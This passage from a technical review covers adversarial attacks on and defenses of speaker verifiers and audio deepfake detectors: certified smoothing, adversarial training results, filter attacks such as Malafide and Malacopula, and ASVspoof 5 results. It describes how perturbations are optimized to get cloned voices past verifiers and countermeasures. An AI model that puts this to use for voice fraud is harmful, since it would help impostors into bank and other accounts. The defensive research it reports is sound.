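A lower ratio is better because the guarantee then covers louder perturbations. With σ = 0.0025, both tasks had a median radius of 0.007996, but the ratio was 83.98 dB for the keywords and 90.97 dB for the environmental sounds. The researchers attribute the gap to the recordings' energy. The keyword recordings lasted one second and the environmental recordings five, at the same average loudness, so the longer recordings had five times the energy, which accounts for the full 7 dB. The strongest noise they tried, σ = 0.02, lowered the ratios to 65.92 and 72.91 dB.

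The radii are identical because 0.007996 is the largest radius that 10,000 noisy copies can certify at this noise level with 99.9% confidence, even if all the copies agree. Doubling it by adding copies alone would take about 90 billion of them, so a larger radius requires stronger noise.

Adding the noise to the log filterbank features instead of the waveform gives a certificate that covers changes to the features. This doesn't translate directly into a limit on changes to the audio an attacker submits, because a tiny change to the waveform can cause a large change in the logarithm of a quiet frequency band. For environmental sounds with σ = 0.02, adding the noise to the features raised the share of recordings that were both classified correctly and certified from 65.53% to 68.42%, but that increase doesn't by itself show greater robustness to changes in the audio.

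Clipping the noisy waveform to between −1 and 1 lowered the same measure from 92.25% to 80.05% for keywords. The effect was so large because the researchers had scaled the recordings to an average amplitude of 1, so clipping cut off much of the sound itself. The theorem still applies, but to a classifier that includes the clipping, so an operator who certifies a verifier has to apply exactly the same processing in live use.

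*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) adds noise to the internal codes of a spoken dialogue model and makes it stronger in some directions than in others. This makes the certified region an ellipsoid, which raised certified accuracy by up to ten points compared with noise that is equally strong in every direction. This guarantee, too, applies to the codes rather than to the audio an attacker submits.

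### Certificates compared with real attacks

Most attacks on speaker verification limit the change to each sample, while the certificate limits the ℓ2 size of the whole perturbation. A perturbation that changes each of n samples by ε has an ℓ2 size of ε√n. Four seconds of audio has 64,000 samples, and √64,000 is about 253. A change of 30 units in 16-bit audio is 0.00092 on a scale from −1 to 1, so changing every sample by that much gives an ℓ2 size of about 0.23. The following table shows the same conversion for other cases. The last column assumes speech with a typical amplitude of 1,000 units.

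| Certificate or attack, four seconds of audio | ℓ2 size | Change per sample, 16-bit units | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate: embedding example, σ = 0.01 | 0.0035 | 0.5 | 67 dB |
| Certificate: 99% of votes, σ = 0.01 | 0.023 | 3 | 50 dB |
| Certificate: 10,000 unanimous copies, σ = 0.01 | 0.032 | 4 | 48 dB |
| Attack: limit in the informed test of voting | 0.039 | 5 | 46 dB |
| Attack: 30 units at every sample | 0.23 | 30 | 30 dB |
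| Attack: FAKEBOB's usual limit of 0.002 | 0.51 | 66 | 24 dB |

The 99% vote certifies against perturbations up to a tenth the size of the 30-unit one. It would rule out some of the quietest attacks, such as the Carlini-Wagner perturbations that averaged 53 dB in the 2022 tests by Chen and colleagues. The embedding certificate doesn't cover even a one-unit change at every sample. Longer recordings reduce the certified change per sample, because the same radius is spread over more samples. Korzh and colleagues think it is probably impossible to certify a per-sample limit that doesn't shrink with length.

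The proof doesn't apply to a recording perturbed beyond the certified radius. Such an attack may still fail, but the operator has to rely on empirical tests again.

If 99% of the noisy copies gave the right answer, certifying the 30-unit perturbation would take noise with a standard deviation of about 0.1, or 3,300 units, more than three times the amplitude of the speech in this example. In the 2021 tests by Joshi and colleagues, noise of this strength followed by a vocoder raised a verifier's EER to 21% without any attack, whereas their fine-tuned network for identifying 40 speakers kept 98% accuracy with twice as much noise. If 99% of a recording's copies gave the right name at that doubled noise level, the certified radius would be 0.47, enough to cover 30 units per sample for 16 seconds. A useful certificate may therefore be possible for identifying speakers in a small, known group well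 before it is possible for verifying a bank's customers.

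## Adversarial training experiments

Adversarial training is meant to make the verifier itself less vulnerable to perturbations by adding attacked recordings, with their correct speaker labels, to its training data. Purifiers, detectors and voting instead protect a verifier that remains vulnerable.

An ordinary speaker classifier learns parameters θ that give a low loss L on recordings x with speaker labels y. Adversarial training instead seeks parameters that give a low loss on the worst perturbed version of each recording:

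$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct speaker. The inner maximization is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the resulting adversarial examples. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so researchers approximate it with FGSM or a few steps of PGD.

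Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, used ten steps of PGD. With invented probabilities, one training step in their setup goes like this:

1. The program draws a batch of recordings. For one of them, the network gives the correct speaker a probability of 90%, so the loss is 0.11.
2. The program runs PGD against the network's current parameters. It may change each sample by up to 0.002, and each step moves a sample by a fifth of that. The probability of the correct speaker drops to 2%, and the loss rises to 3.9.
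3. The program averages the losses for the clean and attacked versions, which gives 2.0.
4. It adjusts the parameters to reduce this average across the batch. The attacked version keeps its original label, so the network learns to disregard the perturbation.

Each update changes the network, so the next batch needs new perturbations. Ten attack steps and two losses take about 12 gradient computations per recording, compared with one in ordinary training. Jati and colleagues used no more than ten attack steps because more would have taken too much computation.

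### From known speakers to new ones

Most verifiers start out as classifiers of training speakers, so developers can use adversarial training on them too. But a robust classifier doesn't necessarily make a robust verifier. Suppose a recording of training speaker A scores 0.80 against A's reference vector and 0.10 against B's, and a perturbation changes these scores to 0.60 and 0.45. The classifier still names A, so the attack on the classifier fails. But if B had an account protected by a verifier with a threshold of 0.40, the same recording would let A into it.

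When a bank uses speaker verification, its customers are not in the training data. The adversarial training loss penalizes perturbations that make one training speaker resemble another, but it does not measure whether a perturbation can make an impostor resemble a customer who enrolls later. Testing this requires attacks on verification trials with new speakers.

### Experiments from 2019 to 2021

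The early study *Adversarial regularization for end-to-end robust speaker verification* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2019) used two kinds of perturbation to train a verifier on TIMIT, a collection of read speech. One came from FGSM and the other from local distributional smoothness (LDS), a method that searches, without using the speaker label, for small changes that strongly alter the network's output. Training with FGSM reduced the EER by 18.89% on the original test set and by 30.11% on the attacked one. Training with LDS reduced it by 5.54% and 22.12%, respectively.

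These reductions are relative, so a reduction of 30.11% would lower an EER of 40% under attack to about 28%, which is still far too high for a bank. Jati and colleagues point out that the study altered the features instead of the audio.

Jati and colleagues attacked the waveform directly, but they tested speaker identification rather than verification. They trained a small convolutional network on 251 LibriSpeech speakers, using 90% of each speaker's recordings for training and the rest for testing. The attacker knew the retrained network's parameters and succeeded if the network named any wrong speaker. The table shows accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

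| Attack | Ordinary training | FGSM training | Lipschitz regularization | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 82% | 96% | 92% |
| FGSM | 25% | 20% | 44% | 73% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ∞ | 2% | 9% | 10% | 58% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% |

Lipschitz regularization penalizes the network if its output changes too much relative to a change in the input. It improved accuracy on clean speech but failed completely against 100 steps of PGD. FGSM training also failed against PGD, and it made the network slightly worse against FGSM itself. Adding white noise rather than computed perturbations to the undefended network's training data left its accuracy under PGD at zero.

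PGD training used 10-step attacks, but much of its protection remained against longer ones. Accuracy was about 48% under 10-step attacks, 45% under 20-step attacks and 43% under 100-step attacks.

Jati and colleagues attribute the failure against the ℓ2 attack to training with a different norm. Another reason is that this attack can keep enlarging the perturbation, with no fixed limit, until it succeeds. The perturbation size it needs is therefore more informative than the accuracy. When Chen and colleagues ran a similar attack in 2022, accuracy was zero with and without adversarial training. But adversarial training lowered the average SNR from 55.87 to 36.96 dB, which means the attacker needed about nine times the amplitude.

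*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) still treats the 2020 comparison as a baseline but notes that it mainly covers digital white-box attacks.

Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training*, tried to improve PGD training by making the training attacks more varied. Their perturbations maximize a sum of three losses:

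$$L_{\text{adv}} = L_{\text{CE}} + L_{\text{FS}} + L_{\text{M}}$$

The first is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second, feature scattering, doesn't use speaker labels and measures how far the network's outputs for the whole batch have moved from its outputs for the clean batch. The third compares the output for the correct speaker with the highest output for any other speaker. The next table shows accuracy on the same 251 speakers, with the same perturbation limit of 0.002. The Carlini-Wagner attack in the table uses the original attack's loss but limits the perturbation size as PGD does.

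| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 40 steps | Carlini-Wagner, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.55% | 6.03% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FGSM | 97.64% | 57.04% | 14.86% | 9.59% | 12.37% |
| Feature scattering | 96.12% | 82.85% | 60.69% | 53.19% | 32.54% |
| PGD | 97.30% | 88.78% | 78.22% | 75.55% | 75.34% |
| Hybrid | 97.68% | 90.06% | 81.12% | 78.84% | 78.52% |

Hybrid training beat PGD training by about three percentage points, but differences between training recipes mattered far more. PGD training left 43% accuracy in the first study, where Jati and colleagues trained for 30 epochs, and about 75% in the second, where Pal and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and gradually lowered the learning rate. Both studies used the same speakers and a network of the same design.

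The 40-step attacks, which Pal and colleagues describe as unseen, are longer versions of attacks that the hybrid method used in training. Transfer attacks are a more independent test. Perturbations computed on the undefended network left the hybrid network's accuracy at 97.58%, almost the same as on clean speech. The researchers left speaker verification and attacks under other norms to future work.

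### Newer speaker encoders

*Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses in Speaker Embedding…* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) applied adversarial training to a more modern encoder, a 34-layer ResNet, to protect speech synthesizers that imitate a voice from a short sample. These synthesizers use the same kind of embedding network as verifiers.

The attacker tried to make a recording's embedding resemble that of a chosen target speaker, and succeeded if the target became the closest match. The attacker used either PGD with 20 steps or Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step size. Both attacks could change each sample by up to 5% of the recording's peak amplitude, usually much more than the 0.002 allowed in the earlier studies. The EERs below are for unattacked VoxCeleb1 trials.

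| Encoder | EER, no attack | Adam attack success | PGD attack success | Average similarity to target under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.957% | 99.53% | 100% | 0.959 |
| Retrained on Adam attacks | 2.350% | 9.65% | 37.85% | 0.546 |
| Retrained on PGD attacks | 4.626% | 1.56% | 4.02% | 0.392 |

Training on the weaker attack gave much less protection against the stronger one. Training on PGD protected against both, but it made errors on genuine verification trials almost five times as frequent. The classifiers in the 2020 studies had lost only about two percentage points of accuracy. Some of the ResNet's loss of accuracy may have come from the fine-tuning itself, which lasted only three epochs and omitted the background noise and reverberation added during the original training.

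The last column shows why these success rates don't apply to verification. PGD rarely made the target the closest match, because the recordings stayed closer to the original speaker, with an average similarity of 0.781. But their average similarity to the target was 0.392, so a verifier that compares them only with the target might accept many of them at a threshold near 0.4. Li and colleagues don't report false acceptance rates under attack or specify whether they recomputed the attacks on each retrained encoder. If they reused recordings made for the original encoder, an informed attacker could do better.

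A diffusion purifier was also tested against perturbations computed on the encoder. It cut the success rate of PGD attacks to 2.34% without retraining, but the purified voice was closest to the original speaker in only 83.98% of cases. In most other cases, it resembled a third person. A detector in front of the purifier was meant to let genuine speech bypass purification.

Self-supervised speech models are much larger, and one model can serve many tasks, so repeating adversarial training for each task is expensive. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, train the model once, on speech without labels:

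$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_\delta \mathrm{LSE}(d_1, \ldots, d_L) + \lambda P(x)\Big]$$

Here $d_\ell$ measures how far the perturbation moves the output of layer ℓ, and LSE is a smooth approximation of the maximum over the layers. The penalty P keeps the model's response to clean speech close to the original, because otherwise the model could reduce the movement by shrinking all its outputs. The researchers then freeze the model and train a small classifier on clean speech. A final stage widens the classifier's margins, so that a perturbation has to move the representation further to change the answer.

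The experiments tested the method on speaker identification with VoxCeleb1. The attacker knew the whole system and ran four attacks, each with 50 steps and two starts. The SNR had to stay at or above 30 dB. A recording counted as correct under attack only if the system identified the speaker correctly under all four. Each table cell gives accuracy on clean speech, then accuracy under attack.

| Training | Wav2Vec2 Large | HuBERT Large | WavLM Large |
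|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% / 0.5% | 90.6% / 0.7% | 94.3% / 0.8% |
| Stabilize the last layer | 84.1% / 15.6% | 87.0% / 18.6% | 91.4% / 19.3% |
| Stabilize all layers | 84.4% / 34.8% | 87.5% / 37.1% | 91.3% / 41.7% |
| Stabilize all layers, widen margins | 83.6% / 37.7% | 86.8% / 41.5% | 90.9% / 44.4% |
| Full adversarial training for this task | 82.1% / 53.0% | – | – |

Full adversarial training remained clearly better on the one model where the researchers tried it, but almost half of the recordings still failed under attack.

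The method that takes less compute may suit verification better than its identification scores suggest. It directly limits how far the representation moves, whoever is speaking. For embeddings of length 1, the cosine score can't change by more than the distance the embedding moves. The robust training also doesn't depend on the speakers in the later task. However, Mousavi and colleagues tested only speakers the classifier had been trained to identify, so the effect on a verifier's false acceptances is unknown.

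### Clustering the feature frames

Chen and colleagues combined PGD training with the input transformations from their 2022 study, including one of their own design. Feature compression (FeCo) merges similar frames in the table of features. For a table of N frames and a chosen ratio, it does the following:

1. It sets the number of clusters K to N times the ratio, rounded up. With a ratio of 0.2, a ten-second recording of about 1,000 frames gets 200 clusters.
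2. The k-means algorithm picks K frames at random as starting centers and groups similar frames around them.
3. FeCo replaces each cluster with the average of its frames and passes the shorter table to the network.

If each frame is a single number and a cluster contains 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, its average is 1.1. Raising the last value by 0.3 raises the average by only 0.1. But a perturbation that shifts all three values equally shifts the average by the same amount, so averaging alone doesn't stop an informed attacker. The random starting centers also make an attack harder, because they change the clusters and their order each time.

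Without retraining, FeCo had given an i-vector system only 20.8% accuracy against 100 steps of PGD, even when the attacker did not account for the defense. For the combined defense, the researchers trained AudioNet, a convolutional network, on 25,652 recordings of 251 LibriSpeech speakers and tested it on 2,887 other recordings of the same people. The system had no enrollment stage and classified each recording as one of the 251 speakers.

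The attacker knew the defense. For random transformations, the attack used expectation over transformation (EOT) with 50 draws per step, and FAKEBOB used 300 queries per round. The table shows accuracy.

| Training | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | FAKEBOB | Kenansville |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.06% | 0% | 0% | 0.35% | 0.03% |
| Adversarial | 95.67% | 58.19% | 53.83% | 85.63% | 0.03% |
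| Adversarial, quantization | 95.74% | 72.12% | 64.08% | 79.84% | 0.31% |
| Adversarial, added noise | 95.57% | 61.10% | 59.22% | 94.69% | 39.80% |
| Adversarial, mean smoothing | 93.59% | 53.83% | 43.12% | 83.55% | 0.03% |
| Adversarial, median smoothing | 92.76% | 49.77% | 44.13% | 76.38% | 0.17% |
| Adversarial, down-sampling | 95.32% | 51.44% | 44.06% | 79.91% | 0.69% |
| Adversarial, FeCo | 97.81% | 93.65% | 85.50% | 98.08% | 39.94% |

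Adding a second defense to adversarial training could reduce its accuracy. Under 100 steps of PGD, smoothing and down-sampling lowered accuracy by about ten points. FeCo raised it by almost 32 points and also improved accuracy on clean speech. Chen and colleagues suggest that FeCo's random clustering gives the network more varied training examples, as augmentation does for images.

### How a better attack changed the result

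The researchers then tuned the attack on 1,000 of the test recordings, varying the number of draws, the number of steps and the step size to find the point where accuracy stopped falling. This took about 50 draws per step for added noise and 275 for FeCo, so the original test had used too few draws for FeCo.

| | Adversarial training alone | With FeCo |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first attack | 53.83% | 85.50% |
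| Accuracy, tuned attack | 47.0% | 60.62% |
| Draws per step, first attack | 1 | 50 |
| Draws per step, tuned attack | 1 | 275 |
| Step size, first attack | ε/5 | ε/5 |
| Step size, tuned attack | ε/40 | ε/20 |
| Gradients per recording, tuned attack | 100 | 27,500 |

FeCo's advantage shrank from 31.67 to 13.62 points. The combined defense got 39.4% of recordings wrong, up from 14.5%, although the network and the permitted perturbation size were the same. The two rounds used different numbers of recordings, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

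Fifty draws can be too few if the gradient varies widely from one random clustering to the next. If the standard deviation is 15 times the size of the true gradient, an average over 50 draws has the right sign about 68% of the time, and an average over 275 draws about 87%. Large steps make the errors more damaging, because when each step is a fifth of the limit, a few wrong steps at the end can undo much of the earlier progress. With smaller steps, the outcome depends on more gradients.

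In the first results, accuracy with FeCo fell by eight points between 10 and 100 steps, which suggests that the search had not finished. The ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack failed on 96.0% of recordings, although an attack without a size limit should nearly always succeed. The attack was set to push recordings only slightly past the decision boundary, so a new random clustering could easily undo its effect. When the researchers made it push further, it succeeded almost every time, but the perturbations were much louder, at an average SNR of 15.61 dB, or about 17% of the speech amplitude.

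The 60.62% is still an upper limit on the defense's accuracy against an informed attacker. The researchers tuned the attack's settings mostly one at a time, and a different combination might work better. K-means also assigns each frame to exactly one cluster, and an ordinary gradient through the averages doesn't reflect when a small change would move a frame to another cluster.

Chen and colleagues tried one FeCo-specific attack on the i-vector system. It repeats each attacked frame about five times so that the copies form a cluster whose average is that frame. The attack recovered nearly the right frames but in the wrong order, and EOT worked better.

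FeCo also makes training computationally intensive. The researchers trained for 300 epochs, with ten attack steps and ten random draws per step. If they attacked every recording in every epoch, the perturbations alone required about 770 million gradients. Training still used far fewer draws than the tuned attack's 275, so the network learned from relatively weak attacks on its own random layer.

### An attack unlike those in training

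Adversarial training did not improve accuracy against Kenansville, the black-box attack that removes components of the speech. The network identified the right speaker in about one of the 2,887 recordings (0.03%), the same as with ordinary training. Learning to resist PGD's small, bounded changes didn't teach the network to recognize a voice with parts missing.

The researchers also added Kenansville recordings to the training data. This gave no protection and significantly lowered accuracy on clean speech. They suggest that the recordings are too close to the decision boundary for the network to learn much from them, and so distorted that they harm what it has already learned. They propose Lipschitz regularization instead, but did not test it.

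Accuracy under the Kenansville attack rose to about 40% with either FeCo or added noise. The attack adjusts how much speech it removes according to the system's decisions, and randomness in those decisions can mislead its search. Because two different transformations gave similar results, the results suggest that the gain came from this randomness rather than from better recognition of damaged speech. An attacker who repeated each query and took the majority decision might undo much of the gain.

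## Defenses of anti-spoofing countermeasures

The anti-spoofing countermeasures used alongside many speaker verifiers are mostly neural networks too, so an attacker can perturb a synthetic voice until the countermeasure classifies it as genuine. Researchers also call these countermeasures audio deepfake detectors, especially when the aim is to check recordings posted online.

### Passing two models at once

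A good clone of the victim's voice often gets past the verifier without any perturbation, which leaves the countermeasure as the main obstacle. But a perturbation that hides the traces of synthesis must also leave the voice recognizable, or the verifier will reject it. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* writes the attacker's problem as a joint objective:

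$$\min_{\delta} \; L_{\text{asv}}(x+\delta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{cm}}(x+\delta)$$

Here x is the synthetic recording. The first loss falls as the verifier scores the voice as more similar to the victim's, the second falls as the countermeasure scores the recording as more genuine, and λ sets the relative weight of the two losses.

Suppose a system accepts a recording only if the verifier scores it at least 0.40 and the countermeasure rates it at least 50% likely to be genuine. A cloned voice scores 0.55 with the verifier, but the countermeasure rates it at 5%, so the system rejects it. A strong perturbation raises the rating to 95% but distorts the voice so much that the verifier's score drops to 0.35, and the attack still fails. A milder perturbation raises the rating to 60% and lowers the score only to 0.45, so the attack succeeds.

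Das and colleagues noted in 2020 that a verifier with a countermeasure might be less vulnerable than a verifier alone, depending on how the system combines them. If the system adds the two scores, a very high score from one model can make up for a low score from the other, which a separate threshold for each score prevents.

### The first attacks on countermeasures

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019) were the first to attack countermeasures with perturbations, in *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of automatic speaker verification*. They built three networks modeled on strong entries in ASVspoof 2019, a public challenge in detecting fake speech. One had 10 million parameters and the other two had about half a million each. The attacker knew all the parameters, altered the log power spectrum of each recording, and rebuilt a waveform from the altered spectrum. The table shows equal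 error rates (EERs) for two limits on the change to each spectrum value.

| Countermeasure | No attack | FGSM, limit 1 | PGD, limit 1 | PGD, limit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN-big | 3.9% | 36.5% | 54.4% | 93.1% |
| LCNN-small | 6.2% | 34.7% | 73.6% | 89.8% |
| SENet12 | 6.1% | 24.9% | 62.7% | 87.2% |

Five listeners heard 50 pairs of original and attacked recordings and had to pick the one in each pair that matched a reference. They were right 48.4% of the time, no better than guessing. Perturbations also transferred between the networks, and they worked better from the large network to the small ones than the reverse.

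These were small networks from 2019. Later countermeasures use self-supervised speech models with hundreds of times as many parameters as the two smaller of these networks, and have proved harder to fool.

### Smoothing and adversarial training

The following year, members of the same team proposed two defenses in *Defense against adversarial attacks on spoofing countermeasures of ASV* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2020). The first treats the spectrogram as an image and smooths it with a median, mean or Gaussian filter. The second retrains the countermeasures on examples whose features were altered by a ten-step PGD attack. The next table gives accuracy for two networks.

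| Test recordings | SENet, ordinary training | VGG, ordinary training | SENet, adversarial training | VGG, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attacked | 48% | 37% | 92% | 99% |
| Attacked, median filter | 82% | 93% | 94% | 99% |
| Attacked, mean filter | 82% | 94% | 94% | 99% |
| Attacked, Gaussian filter | 79% | 84% | 84% | 87% |

Adversarial training provides most of the protection in the combined defense. Adding a median or mean filter improved performance by about one percentage point, while adding a Gaussian filter reduced it by about ten. This drop suggests that the Gaussian filter also harms unattacked speech, but the researchers tested the filters only on attacked recordings.

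The attacker knew the network's parameters but not that a filter would be applied. In a 2022 survey, Lan and colleagues criticized the lack of adaptive attacks. In tests on speaker recognition that year, mean smoothing gave no protection against PGD even when the attacker didn't account for the smoothing. Wu and colleagues don't specify whether they computed new perturbations for the retrained networks or reused those made for the original networks. If they reused them, the 92% and 99% figures apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the retraining. The test recordings also came from the same speech generators as the training data, which made the task easier than detecting speech from an unfamiliar generator. *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2022), a review of the field, points out that the team tested the defense only against PGD and that it may do worse against other attacks.

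The team's second defense of 2020, presented at Interspeech, used Mockingjay, a self-supervised model that learns to reconstruct masked frames of speech. The countermeasure received Mockingjay's internal representation of the recording instead of the spectrogram. In the test, the attacker had no access to the defended system and used perturbations computed on other countermeasures. The researchers measured the size of the perturbation relative to the speech signal in each layer of the network and found that the self-supervised representation kept perturbations from transferring. The test provides little evidence of how well the defense works against an attacker who downloads Mockingjay and computes perturbations through it.

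### Retraining a deepfake detector

Kawa, Plata and Syga (2022), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection*, tested adversarial training on more varied data, with fake speech from more than 100 generation methods. They attacked the waveform with FGSM, ten steps of ℓ2 PGD, and FAB, which searches for a small change that crosses the decision boundary.

Attacks differ in how hard they are to learn, so the researchers let the training program choose among them. Each kind of attack, and the option of no attack, has a weight that determines how often the program picks it. After a batch with option i, the program updates that option's weight:

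$$w_i \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{5}\min(\text{loss}_i, 1) + \tfrac{4}{5}\, w_i$$

The program then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and averages them with fixed proportions that give unattacked speech a third. Suppose there are three attacks, and PGD has a weight of 0.20 and produces a loss of 0.8. Its weight rises to 0.32, and after rescaling and averaging, the program picks PGD about 25% of the time. Without the fixed proportions, training could concentrate on one attack and neglect unattacked speech.

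The researchers retrained LCNN, the most widely used of their three detectors. The table shows its EER at the strongest setting of each attack.

| Attack on LCNN | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.27% | 8.82% |
| FGSM, white-box | 70.72% | 11.44% |
| PGD, white-box | 97.91% | 18.70% |
| FAB, white-box | 63.21% | 12.46% |
| PGD, transferred from SpecRNet | 29.08% | 14.34% |
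| PGD, transferred from RawNet3 | 6.30% | 9.45% |

Retraining greatly reduced the damage from white-box attacks, but it almost quadrupled the error without an attack, which Kawa and colleagues call satisfactory. For transferred perturbations, the average EER over all 18 combinations of attack, setting and substitute network fell only from 12.8% to 11.3%, and the EER rose in nine of them. This training would therefore help little against attackers who have no access to the detector's parameters. The PGD attack used only ten steps, so a longer one might do more damage.

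### Filters instead of added noise

Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Malafide*, attacked countermeasures with a filter instead of an added perturbation. An additive attack on four seconds of audio has to find 64,000 numbers, and they suit only that recording. Malafide finds one short list of coefficients m and applies it to every recording from the same speech generator:

$$y[n] = \sum_k m[k]\, x[n-k]$$

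The attacker's filter makes each output sample a weighted sum of nearby input samples. The current sample's weight is fixed at 1, so the original speech always passes through, and the attacker optimizes the other weights by gradient ascent on the countermeasure's score. The filter doesn't depend on the length of the recording or the words spoken, and it can run during a live call. A filter computed against RawNet2, a countermeasure that works directly on the waveform, weakened the sound around 450 Hz, 900 Hz, 1.3 kHz, 4 kHz and 8 kHz. RawNet2 probably detects traces of the speech generator at these frequencies.

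Defenses designed for small additive perturbations don't necessarily work against filters. A filter produces almost nothing in a silent pause, so a detector that looks for noise there has little to detect. A filter can also change the waveform a lot without adding a sound. For example, removing a frequency band that contains 1% of the energy changes the waveform as much as adding a perturbation at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB. Such a perturbation is louder than most attacks on verifiers, but a listener may notice only a slight change in tone when the band is removed.

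The researchers computed the filters on half of the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation recordings and tested them on the other half. They attacked RawNet2 and AASIST, which both work on the waveform, and a countermeasure built on the self-supervised model wav2vec 2.0. The table shows EERs for filters of 257 coefficients, each computed with full knowledge of the countermeasure. The last two columns are for a system that combines the countermeasure's score with a verifier's.

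| Countermeasure | Alone, no filter | Alone, filter | With verifier, no filter | With verifier, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.71% | 9.73% | 1.23% | 11.21% |
| RawNet2 | 3.29% | 21.46% | 2.62% | 6.96% |
| Self-supervised | 1.01% | 6.81% | 1.46% | 1.57% |

The filter raised the self-supervised countermeasure's error almost sevenfold but hardly changed the combined system's. Panariello and colleagues suggest that fooling this more complex model takes so much distortion that the clone no longer fools the verifier. The columns aren't fully comparable, because the combined test also includes ordinary impostors, who are easier to reject.

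Longer filters gave the attacker more control but added audible reverberation. Filters computed on AASIST raised RawNet2's EER to as much as 23.93%, but raised the self-supervised model's EER to at most 3.63%. Filters computed on the self-supervised model made fake speech easier for AASIST to detect, lowering its EER from 0.71% to between 0.04% and 0.23%.

Self-supervised models are public, so attackers can use them too. *Spoofing Attacker Also Benefits from Self-Supervised Pretrained Model (2023)* describes an attacker who trains a second model to transform synthetic speech until its self-supervised embedding is indistinguishable from that of genuine speech.

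### A filter aimed at the verifier

Todisco, Panariello and colleagues (2024), in *Malacopula*, designed a companion attack for clones that don't resemble the victim closely enough. It uses up to five filters side by side, each applied to a different power of the waveform:

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} x^k * c_k$$

The asterisk stands for filtering, and a final step rescales the result. An ordinary filter can only strengthen, weaken or delay existing frequencies, but raising the signal to a power creates new ones. For example, squaring a 200 Hz tone produces one at 400 Hz. This lets Malacopula reshape a voice more freely, but the attacker needs a separate set of filters for each victim and speech generator.

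The researchers computed the filters on the speaker network CAM++, used ECAPA to choose the best ones, and tested them on a third network, ERes2Net. All three networks accepted more filtered clones than unfiltered ones, and the increase was largest for CAM++. However, AASIST detected the filtered clones better than the originals for 11 of 13 speech generators, and only slightly worse for the other two. Estimated sound quality fell from a typical 3 or 4 to between 1 and 2 on a five-point scale.

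A change that fools the verifier can also make an attack easier for the countermeasure to detect. Todisco and colleagues caution that their recordings were clean. Malacopula's distortion resembles background or channel noise, so a countermeasure might miss it in an ordinary phone call.

### The adversarial attacks in ASVspoof 5

ASVspoof 5, held in 2024, was the first edition of the challenge to include adversarial attacks. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organizers built the dataset. Volunteers cloned voices with modern speech generators, which they tuned against stand-in verifiers and countermeasures. The organizers then applied two adversarial filters, Malafide and Malacopula, to some of the cloned speech. Of the 16 attacks in the evaluation set, three use Malafide, three use Malacopula and one uses both. The genuine speech comes from audiobooks that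 volunteers recorded with many different microphones, and codecs compress much of the data.

In the first of the benchmark's two tracks, a countermeasure works alone. The organizers' RawNet2 and AASIST systems had equal error rates (EERs) of 36.04% and 29.12%. AASIST's EER had been below 1% on the 2019 data. The best entry trained only on the supplied data reached 8.61%. Entrants who could use outside data did better, mostly with self-supervised models, and the best reached 2.59%.

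The second track tests the whole decision, using a weighted sum of three error rates at the best threshold:

$$1.58\, P_{\text{miss}} + 0.16\, P_{\text{impostor}} + 0.84\, P_{\text{spoof}}$$

The score combines the share of genuine users rejected, the share of ordinary impostors accepted and the share of fakes accepted. The organizers' verifier scored 0.687 without a countermeasure. The best entry scored 0.281 with the supplied data and 0.076 with outside data.

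These figures pool filtered and unfiltered attacks. In their later evaluation, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, report that many of the 53 teams' systems performed well overall but got worse under adversarial attacks and neural codecs. Newer systems give more detail:

- *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR (2026)* sorts recordings into target speakers, other speakers and fakes. Six of the seven filtered attacks were among those it most often confused with real speech.
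- *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning (2026)* had a countermeasure EER of 3.60% overall and 4.97% on one Malacopula attack. An unfiltered attack, made with the pre-trained speech generator YourTTS, was harder still, at 7.74%.
- *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M (2026)*, a commercial model from November, detected at least 99.9% of the recordings in 15 of the 16 attacks, including those with both kinds of filter. Its overall EER was less than an eighteenth of the best challenge entry's. YourTTS caused almost half of its 302 errors.

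Detectors have thus largely caught up with these particular recordings. But ASVspoof 5 is a non-adaptive test, because the organizers fixed the filters before anyone submitted a system. It compares all systems on the same test and shows that a countermeasure can detect filters computed on other models. It doesn't cover an attacker who computes a new Malafide filter against the countermeasure in use, the attack that sharply raised the EERs in 2023.

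The challenge organizers evaluated each entry at its best threshold and at one calculated in advance from assumed costs and attack rates. The entry with the lowest error in the open first track accepted every fake at the precalculated threshold, because its scores ran from 0 to 1 and the threshold was about −0.64. An operator could fix this by recalibrating the scores, but a ranking by EER does not show that recalibration is needed.

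### Ordinary distortions and automated searches

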